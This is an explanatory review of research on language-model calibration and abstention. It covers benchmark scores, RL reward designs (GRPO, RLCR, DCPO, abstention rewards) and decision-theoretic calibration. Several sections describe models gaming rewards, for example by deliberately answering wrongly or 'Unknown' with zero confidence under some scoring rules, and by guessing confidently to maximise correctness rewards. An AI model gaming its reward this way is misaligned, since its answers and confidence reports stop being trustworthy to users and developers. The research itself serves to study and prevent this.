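| September | Claude Fable 5.1 (67% right) | about 24% | GPT-6 Astra (44) | at most about 21% |
| Version 1.1, from October | Claude Fable 5.2 (79% right) | about 12% | Claude Fable 5.2 (67) | about 12% |

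In April, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy but third for net score. By September the gap at the top was one point, and in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) the same model leads both rankings. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

A third ranking, by hallucination rate, has different leaders again. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's figures imply a rate of about 57%, because it answered more than half of the 21% of questions it did not get right wrongly instead of abstaining. The Gemini models answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, but their net scores imply that they got no more than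 about two-thirds right.

Which model is better therefore depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. With a penalty of 1, Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would score −29, and a Gemini 4 model would score higher than that with an accuracy of only 10%. Claude Fable 5.2 might abstain more if a user told it about the higher penalty, but these results don't measure that.

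A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing little, since a model that always abstains has a rate of zero. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. But the leading models have improved on both measures. In the benchmark's original 2025 results, the highest net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

### From test scores to training rewards

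Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually scores answers as these tests do, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard question, abstaining in seven and guessing in one. If the guess is right, the average reward is 0.125, and the algorithm makes guessing more likely. If the guess is wrong, all eight attempts earn 0, and the algorithm changes nothing. Training can therefore make this model guess more often, but never less often. If a wrong guess instead lost 3 points, it would lower the average to −0.375, and the algorithm would make guessing less likely.

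Test scores also influence models indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data, methods and the version to release. Kalai and colleagues show that these choices favour guessing, but they don't measure how many hallucinations result.

The GPT-4 results that Kalai and Vempala cited are early evidence that later training can damage calibration. OpenAI's 2023 plots show that before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct, but the match was worse afterwards.

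Pretraining encourages this match because it minimises a loss that depends on the probability the model gives to the actual text. If the model gives too much probability to a whole group of statements, scaling that probability down reduces the loss, so training tends to correct the error. A reward for good answers doesn't have this effect. However, GPT-4's reinforcement learning relied on human feedback, so the plots don't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers.

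### A training algorithm that exaggerates confidence

A developer can add a proper scoring rule to the reward, as Damani and colleagues did, so that a model gets the highest expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. But the training algorithm can undo this benefit. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this problem in a popular algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts at the same question from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

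Bereket and Leskovec trained models to forecast yes-or-no outcomes that are partly random. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule. To see what goes wrong, take an event that happens 80% of the time and a group of two forecasts, one of 80% and one of 95%. The table gives the result for the 95% forecast:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
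|---|---|---|---|
| Reward compared with the group average | +0.09 | −0.69 | −0.07 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

Before the division, the 95% forecast does worse than the honest one on average, because its rare losses are much larger than its frequent gains. The division makes gains and losses the same size, so the 95% forecast, which gains more often than it loses, now does better on average. In larger groups the sizes don't become exactly equal, but Bereket and Leskovec show that GRPO still overrates extreme forecasts once the model's forecasts cluster around the true probability. The bias grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

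In a simulation with 20 types of question, a model trained with GRPO forecast 99% for every event with a true probability above one half and 1% for the rest, which were the limits of the allowed range. Its ECE was 0.24, compared with less than 0.01 for GRPO without the division and for two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO. All four had an accuracy of 75%, where a forecast counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. GRPO also gave likely and nearly certain events the same forecast, and AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75.

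The same thing happened when Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether altering a gene would have a strong effect on cells. Standard GRPO produced an ECE of 0.29, while the other three methods produced 0.04 or less with almost the same accuracy. In these experiments, then, developers could remove the overconfidence by leaving out the division, without losing accuracy. The experiments cover forecasts of uncertain events, so they don't show how much the division contributes to overconfidence when a model trains on mathematics problems with a single right answer.

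### Answering questions that have no answer

Training a model to reason step by step can improve its answers but make it worse at recognising when not to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which include questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, and it did so even in mathematics and science, where developers explicitly train models to reason. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

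Rewarding correct answers is a plausible cause. Automatic checking requires questions with known answers, so this training rarely includes questions on which a model should abstain. But reasoning training also changes other things, so the 24% figure doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the reward.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models indicate whether a problem has a solution, even when the models fail to abstain, so the failure is not simply a lack of information. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

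Before a model writes its first word, it scores every word it could begin with. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin by taking the highest score for a word that begins an answer and subtracting the highest score for a word that begins an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive margin means that the model favours answering, and the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

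The margin was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% for the best model and 41% for the worst). Raising the cut-off would prevent some of these unwarranted answers, but would also make the model abstain on more questions it could answer.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to typically about 5% of each model's components. Components in the earlier layers increase the model's preference for answering, and components in later layers shift it back towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse it. Amplifying the first group tenfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, while amplifying the second group a thousandfold barely reduced unwarranted answers. Because the study examined only finished models, it can't show whether rewards for correct answers created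 this imbalance.

The components still contain more information than the margin does. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components' activity, and it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. It also made 2.5 times fewer mistaken abstentions, so its gains did not come from simply abstaining more often.

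## Can a model be trained to be both accurate and calibrated?

A developer can reward a model for both correct answers and calibrated confidence, as Damani and colleagues did in 2025 with a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). They proved that a model earns the highest expected reward by giving its best answer and stating its true chance of being right, and their own models lost almost no accuracy. Other teams have since reported larger losses of accuracy with the same reward. These losses don't contradict the proof, which identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

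### A reward for correct answers and honest confidence

In RLCR, the model reasons about a question, gives an answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared error of its confidence:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer scores 0.19 and a wrong one scores −0.01.

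If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score itself, the model does best by stating its true chance p of being right. Its average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance.

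Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct receives an average reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence therefore receives the same reward as a right answer with 100% confidence, and is much easier to produce. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, it began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but left it with 0% accuracy.

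### When deliberate mistakes pay

Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always remove this incentive. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that a model maximises on average by reporting its true confidence. They proved that the model also maximises such a reward by giving the answer most likely to be right if, as its stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one.

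RLCR only just meets this condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If a developer doubled the penalty for squared error, a right answer at zero confidence would earn −1 and a wrong one would still earn 0. A model that tried to answer correctly and reported its true probability of being right, p, would then earn 2p² − p on average. This is negative when p is below 50%, so on hard questions the model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

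The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, fails the condition however large the reward for correctness, because its penalty for a right answer, −ln(q), grows without limit as the stated confidence q approaches zero. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a deliberate mistake scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a toy task in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt told the model that it could also give the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence, so it didn't have to discover this option itself. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model answered −1 almost every time, which gave it an ECE of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0%. When trained with RLCR, it reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. When they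 used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, accuracy was still 59.5%.

Tan and colleagues then found deliberate mistakes on ordinary questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on a version of HotpotQA with some passages missing, and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
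| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. It sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. On one set of mathematics problems, however, the doubled penalty had almost no effect, and on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

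Scaling down the logarithmic score can remove most of a model's incentive to give up on answers that are unlikely to be right. Tan and colleagues divided the score by about 5.3, which removes this incentive for any answer with more than a 0.5% chance of being right. Accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained on correctness alone.

### How much accuracy did RLCR cost?

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant passages removed so that the model would meet questions it couldn't answer reliably. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets:

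| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model was not just reporting its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. On the other datasets, the model was still far from calibrated, with an ECE of 0.21, but correctness training had worsened calibration there.

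The results were similar for mathematics, where accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% without it, and ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, lost 0.4 and 0.9 points of accuracy on HotpotQA. That test had at most 1,000 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance.

A larger loss of accuracy had little to do with calibration. One version of the mathematics model, which was first trained on written examples of how to analyse uncertainty, had an accuracy of 43.8% on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. Damani and colleagues read its outputs and found that it often worked out the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

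### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a single reward covers both. Their alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), separately rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness and the tokens that state the confidence for calibration. A badly chosen confidence level therefore does not directly affect how the model learns to reason.

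They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on five sets of competition problems, including the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

| Training | Average accuracy | Average ECE | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, no stated confidence | 60.4% | 0.248 | 42.5% |
| Correctness only, with stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 40.0% |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 32.8% |
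| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 41.6% |

The ECE in the top row uses the probability the model assigned to its output, and the other rows use the confidence the model wrote.

RLCR's average accuracy is 3.9 points below that of the model trained only for correctness, but only 0.9 points below when that model is also asked to state its confidence. Most of the gap therefore appears without any reward for calibration. Neither comparison is ideal. The correctness-only model was never trained to state its confidence, so the request itself may have lowered its accuracy. A fairer baseline would have been trained with the same prompt but without a calibration reward.

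The 7.2-point gap on AIME 2024 is more striking, but it amounts to only about two of the exam's 30 problems. Other comparisons by Ma and colleagues are stronger evidence of a loss. RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training on all five tests with the larger Qwen3-14B, and on 500 mathematics problems it reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.3% to 28.8%. Each comparison has only one baseline, so these results don't show how much of the loss came from asking the model to state its confidence.

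The best evidence for separate rewards is that removing the separation from DCPO, while keeping the rest of the method, lowered average accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258. Damani and colleagues had earlier tried a similar separation on HotpotQA. They took a model already trained for correctness and applied a calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. The resulting model matched RLCR's accuracy, at 62.0%, but had a higher ECE, at 0.08.

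Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. The reward sets a target halfway between the outcome of the answer and the average accuracy of the group of attempts, then penalises the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and that target. Suppose a model gets 60% of its attempts right but can't tell which ones. The target is 0.8 for right attempts and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating 60% gives an average error of 0.24, and stating 80% gives 0.20, so the reward favours overconfidence. DCPO nevertheless had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR in these tests.

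*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) compared RLCR with correctness-only training on three tasks. RLCR was more accurate on medical diagnosis (55% vs. 50%) but less accurate on a harder version of HotpotQA (17% vs. 19%) and on programming (27% vs. 29%).

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues support their argument with two mathematical claims. One is that training for correctness, without a term that encourages variety, forces a model to put all its probability on a single output. Their appendix shows that this is false, because any mixture of correct outputs reaches the same maximum accuracy. For example, a model that alternates between two valid proofs does as well as one that always gives the same proof. Training may still tend towards a single output for other reasons, and in their experiments the model's average probability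 for its output rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

They also claim that, in an overconfident model, a training step that improves accuracy must make calibration worse. To prove this, they assume that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Making right answers more common then raises average confidence, which was already too high.

But accuracy rises too, and the proof leaves this out. Suppose a model is right half the time, with 95% confidence in its right answers and 85% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 90%, 40 points above its accuracy. If training raises its accuracy to 60%, its average confidence rises to 91% and the gap shrinks to 31 points. The gap appears to grow to 41 points only if one compares the new confidence with the old accuracy of 50%.

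Ma and colleagues define calibration by comparing confidence with the model's current accuracy, so the derivative should include the change in accuracy. They omit that term from their proof and cite an "Assumption 3", although they list only two assumptions. Assuming that accuracy stays fixed would justify the step, but it would also rule out the improvement in the example.

Including the missing term reverses the result for squared error. Let a be the model's accuracy, c its average confidence, and d the difference between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. In the setting of the proof, the effect of an accuracy-raising step on calibration is proportional to:

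- −(c − a) × a(1 − a) × d, with the target fixed
- (c − a) × a(1 − a) × (1 − d), with the target moving

For an overconfident model, c is greater than a. Since d is less than 1, the corrected effect is positive, so better accuracy improves calibration. When confidence is high, the squared-error term in RLCR's reward also strengthens the incentive to be right. At 90% confidence, it subtracts 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. Something else must therefore explain the accuracy losses in the experiments.

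### How training can miss the optimum

One possible explanation is that RLCR gives a weak incentive to be right when confidence is low. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer gets 2q more reward than a wrong one. This difference is 1.8 points at 90% confidence and 0.2 points at 10%, whereas it is always 1 point with a correctness-only reward. As a model learns that it usually fails on hard problems, it lowers its confidence and then learns less from each success. This slows progress towards the optimum but doesn't change the optimum itself. Algorithms that rescale the rewards for each question, as standard GRPO does, can partly offset the slowdown.

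Some results fit this explanation. In Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR was less accurate than the correctness-only model with stated confidence on both AIME exams, where accuracy was lowest, but 1.6 to 3.0 points more accurate on the three easier tests. Tan and colleagues tried a reward that meets their condition but gives about half of RLCR's incentive at low confidence. On the easiest third or so of the range in a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy was 33% with this reward, compared with 53% with correctness-only training and 51% with RLCR. But with RLCR, Qwen2.5-3B lost only slightly more accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones, and never lost more than about 2 points. Neither team tested the explanation directly.

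Training can also leave the stated confidence almost unchanged. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with an RLCR-style reward for 437 steps. Average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so a better set-up might have worked. A likely difficulty, noted in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that the model already produces. If a model almost never says "60%", training has few chances to reward it for doing so. Supervised training, which shows the model the desired confidence directly, reduced Qwen3-14B's ECE to 0.031.

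### Rewards for abstaining

A simpler reward, closely related to RLCR, doesn't use numerical confidence and gives the model some credit for saying "I don't know". For a confidence threshold t, a score that penalizes wrong answers can be rescaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns 0. A stated confidence of 70% can be read as a decision to answer at every threshold below 70% and abstain at every one above it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proves that RLCR's reward is twice the average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

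An abstention reward uses one threshold at a time, so it teaches a model less about its exact confidence. Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they later required it to answer every HotpotQA question, its accuracy was 62.1%, the same as RLCR's, but its ECE was 0.31.

The size of the abstention reward matters a great deal. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so answering pays only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the reward for abstaining:

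| Reward for abstaining | Chance needed to answer | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. A reward of 0.3 lowered its errors by 22 percentage points, but also lowered its correct answers by nearly 20. The test had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

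The models' starting accuracy helps explain why only Granite stopped answering altogether. Granite initially got 46.8% of questions right, so answering everything earned it an average reward of −0.06 per question, compared with 0.3 for always abstaining. Qwen earned 0.35 by answering everything, so always abstaining would have lowered its reward. It raised its reward to about 0.50 by abstaining selectively.

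Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same pattern in a maze where an agent could reach a difficult goal for 1 point or an easy safe square for less. When the safe square was worth 0.4 points, two standard algorithms soon trained the agent to go there every time, but at 0.1 points the agent stopped going there. Once nearly every attempt ends the same way, the rewards are nearly identical and the algorithm has little to learn from. Arora and colleagues proved that the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability of the other outcomes.

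Their remedy, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with:

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(probability of no error)

Here c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. Because of the logarithm, doubling the success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as doubling it from 40% to 80%, so a model that nearly always abstains is still strongly rewarded for solving more problems. In practice, though, the method needs an occasional success to learn from.

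Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics at five levels of caution, each indicated by a phrase in the prompt. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of problems solved fell by 3.1 percentage points. At that setting, the model abstained on at least 73% of attempts. It also solved more problems with fewer errors than an RLCR model that abstained when its confidence fell below a chosen threshold.

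In the game Minesweeper, caution even increased the win rate. A player who hits a mine loses at once, and one who stops safely before clearing the board gets partial credit. With c at 0.5, the share of games won rose from 67.4% to 77.4%, and the share that ended on a mine fell from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that avoiding mines kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

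Model size may also affect the trade-off. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* trains models to answer only when they can meet a requested level of accuracy. Compared with RLCR, this training made a model with 4 billion parameters less overconfident but lowered its overall score. It made a model with 30 billion parameters less overconfident and also raised its score.

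### Leaving the answering model unchanged

A developer can avoid any loss of answering ability by training a second model to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, a separate confidence model reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.07, and accuracy stayed at 63.0% because the answers did not change. The drawback is that the developer has to train and run two large models.

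Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches with Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They tried several forms of reinforcement learning with penalties for errors, but the differences between them varied across three training runs and were inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that the algorithm compares each response with others to the same question. If all of them are answers rather than abstentions, a higher penalty for answering lowers every reward equally, so it cancels out in the comparison.

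A separate selector did better than a filter based on the original model's own assessment of its answers. The selector was a small add-on to the same model that learned to predict whether an answer was right, and the system showed only answers above a required confidence. At a threshold of 65%, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. At 85%, the filter answered only two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 20.9% of them with an error rate of 11.3%.

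These gains only partly carried over to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. The selector again scored higher on average than the original filter, but 43% of the answers it showed were wrong. Because errors were penalized, it would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

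## Does a better calibrated system lead to better decisions?

Some systems show only answers above a confidence cut-off. If the confidence is calibrated and the cut-off matches the penalty for errors, showing those answers can't lose points on average. A similar guarantee covers every other decision, but only for a user who treats each stated probability as correct. This guarantee only rules out a loss, so a calibrated system can still leave its user no better off than having no system. People often give stated confidence too little weight, and in some experiments they made better decisions when a system exaggerated its confidence.

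### Calibration for an ideal user

Economists often study an ideal user who treats each stated probability as true and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. For example, such a user might get 1 point for carrying an umbrella on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 points otherwise. They would then carry the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%.

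At the end of the year, the user can check whether a consistent change of habit would have paid off, such as leaving the umbrella at home on every day they carried it. Swap regret is the most that such a change would have gained per decision:

swap regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [U(σ(aₜ), yₜ) − U(aₜ, yₜ)]

Here T is the number of decisions, aₜ is the action the user took, yₜ is the outcome and U is the payoff. The rule σ replaces each action with another one or leaves it unchanged.

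Perfectly calibrated forecasts give zero swap regret in every decision task. On the days with a forecast of 30%, it rains 30% of the time, so the action with the highest expected payoff at 30% also earns the most over those days. The same is true of every other forecast value, so swapping one action for another can't raise the total payoff. The argument works for any payoffs, so a forecaster doesn't need to know what its users are deciding. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) traces the result to work that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1997.

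A miscalibrated forecast always causes regret in some task. Suppose it rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 60%, and a user has to state a probability of rain and scores 1 minus the squared error. On those days, the user would score 0.04 more on average by stating 80% instead of 60%.

A particular user may not need full calibration. The umbrella user has no regret if the forecasts are right on average over the days they carry an umbrella and, separately, over the days they don't, even if individual forecast values are miscalibrated. This weaker property is called decision calibration. Roth and Shi proved that a forecaster can keep swap regret low for all users at once without being fully calibrated.

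### What miscalibration costs

ECE measures how far forecasts are from the true frequencies, which can differ from how much a user loses by trusting them. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example with two forecasts. On half of the days, the forecast is 40%, but it rains on only 20% of them. On the other half, the forecast is 60%, but it rains on 80%. The ECE is 0.2, yet a user who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the true frequency.

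Another user could lose a lot from the same forecasts. Suppose this user can either bet on rain or dry weather, earning 1 point for a correct bet, or take a sure 0.61 points. With forecasts of 40% and 60%, neither bet seems worth more than 0.6 points, so the user always takes the sure payoff. With corrected forecasts of 20% and 80%, the user would bet every day.

| User's options | Payoff with the original forecasts | Payoff with corrected forecasts | Loss |
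|---|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella or leave it at home | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Bet on rain, bet on dry weather or take a sure 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.19 |

Hu and Wu define the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) as the largest such loss over all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. In this example the CDL is 0.2, and the loss approaches that value as the sure payoff gets closer to 0.6.

The loss in a single task can be larger than the user's swap regret. The user with the sure payoff took the same action every day, and betting on rain every day instead would have earned only 0.5. Correcting the forecasts helps more because it lets the user bet differently on the two kinds of day.

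Hu and Wu show that CDL lies between the square of ECE and twice ECE, so an ECE of 0.1 is compatible with a worst-case loss anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. The loss is small when forecasts take many different values and each is slightly wrong. Suppose a forecaster uses every whole percentage from 1% to 99% equally often, and the event always happens one percentage point more often than stated. The ECE is 0.01, but a user making a yes-or-no decision chooses wrongly only when their cut-off falls between the forecast and the true probability. This happens for only one of the 99 values, where the average loss is at most 0.02, so the overall loss is at most about 0.0002.

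Hu and Wu also give a forecasting algorithm that, even when an adversary picks the outcomes, reduces CDL faster than any algorithm is guaranteed to reduce ECE. A developer who insists on a low ECE may therefore be asking for more than users need.

Grouping similar forecasts can also cause the opposite problem and hide a large loss. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day, with equal numbers of dry and rainy days. The umbrella user is wrong every day. A tester who puts both forecasts in one group would find an average forecast of 50%, rain on 50% of days and an ECE of zero.

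Measures that ignore tiny changes in the forecasts are also close to zero here, because the forecasts are almost identical to a calibrated forecast of 50% every day. Hartline and colleagues suggest adding random noise to such forecasts. The umbrella user would then be right about half of the time, which is the best possible result with a 50% forecast.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that CDL has a practical drawback of its own. If every forecast in a test has a different value, the event's observed frequency at each value is either 0% or 100%. With hindsight, a tester could "correct" every forecast to match its outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between one third and two thirds would have a measured CDL of at least 1/9, no matter how long the test. Bairaktari and colleagues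 proved that no measure can avoid this problem and still limit the loss of an ideal user in every task.

Successors to CDL relax one of these demands. In 2025, Rossellini and colleagues introduced the cutoff calibration error, which covers only corrections that preserve the order of the forecasts, and Gopalan and colleagues studied other restricted sets of corrections. Measures restricted in this way can miss some kinds of miscalibration. Bairaktari and colleagues' Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss allows every correction, but the user must, roughly speaking, round each forecast to a coarser value before acting on it. The measure then limits the user's full swap regret, and a tester can estimate the measure from a sample with nearly the smallest error possible.

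### Calibrated forecasts that don't help

Someone who forecasts the average frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and a person who relies on that forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella has no swap regret but learns nothing about which days will be rainy. A forecaster with an interest in the decision can influence it through the choice of what to reveal, while staying calibrated. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible.

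Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor can choose how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result. The investigation that gets the prosecutor the most convictions points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the remaining 40.

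| Judge's information | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70% |
| The prosecutor's investigation | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| Full information | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The investigation can be treated as a forecast that gives 60 defendants a 50% probability of guilt and 40 defendants a probability of zero. Both probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but she still can't do better than convict all 60. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the example assumes that she then convicts. If the investigation implicated slightly fewer innocent people, she would prefer to convict. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as with no information, but her mistakes now put innocent people in prison instead of letting guilty people go free.

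The prosecutor chose forecasts that are worthless to a judge with a cut-off of 50%, but the usual scores don't show this. Compared with a forecast of 30% for everyone, the prosecutor's forecasts improve the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.15 and AUROC from 0.5 to 0.79. They would also help a judge who convicts at any probability above 10%. With the 30% forecast that judge would convict everybody, but with the prosecutor's forecasts the judge could acquit 40 innocent people.

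A user can't rule out this kind of steering by checking the forecaster's record. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who makes repeated forecasts and loses credibility if they fail a calibration test. In one example, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's 80% of the time. An honest expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one.

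The expert can also pass the test by forecasting only 60% and 40%. After a rainy day, the expert forecasts 60% two-thirds of the time and 40% otherwise. After a dry day, the expert forecasts 40% two-thirds of the time and 60% otherwise. It then rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast and on 40% of the days with a 40% forecast. The umbrella user is right 60% of the time with these forecasts and 80% of the time with the honest ones.

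Jain and Perchet proved that if the penalty for failing the calibration test is large enough, the expert's best long-run payoff is the same as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model. They apply this to a financial platform that benefits both from a reputation for precise forecasts and from the time users spend on its site, and find that the platform's best choice can be to give vague forecasts. Passing a calibration test also doesn't prove expertise. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about how outcomes arise can still become calibrated over time.

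*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method for training a predictor. Tang and colleagues proved that every way of deciding what to reveal, including the prosecutor's, corresponds to a perfectly calibrated predictor, and vice versa. Their algorithm uses data to find the approximately decision-calibrated predictor that brings its owner the highest payoff. Given enough data, the owner does almost as well as someone who knows the true probabilities and chooses from the same set of predictors.

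The users have almost no swap regret, so they can gain almost nothing by consistently replacing one action with another. The owner's aims may also be benign. Tang and colleagues suggest that a government could shape its forecasts so that farmers choose a wider range of crops, or that an electricity company could encourage people to save energy when the grid is under strain.

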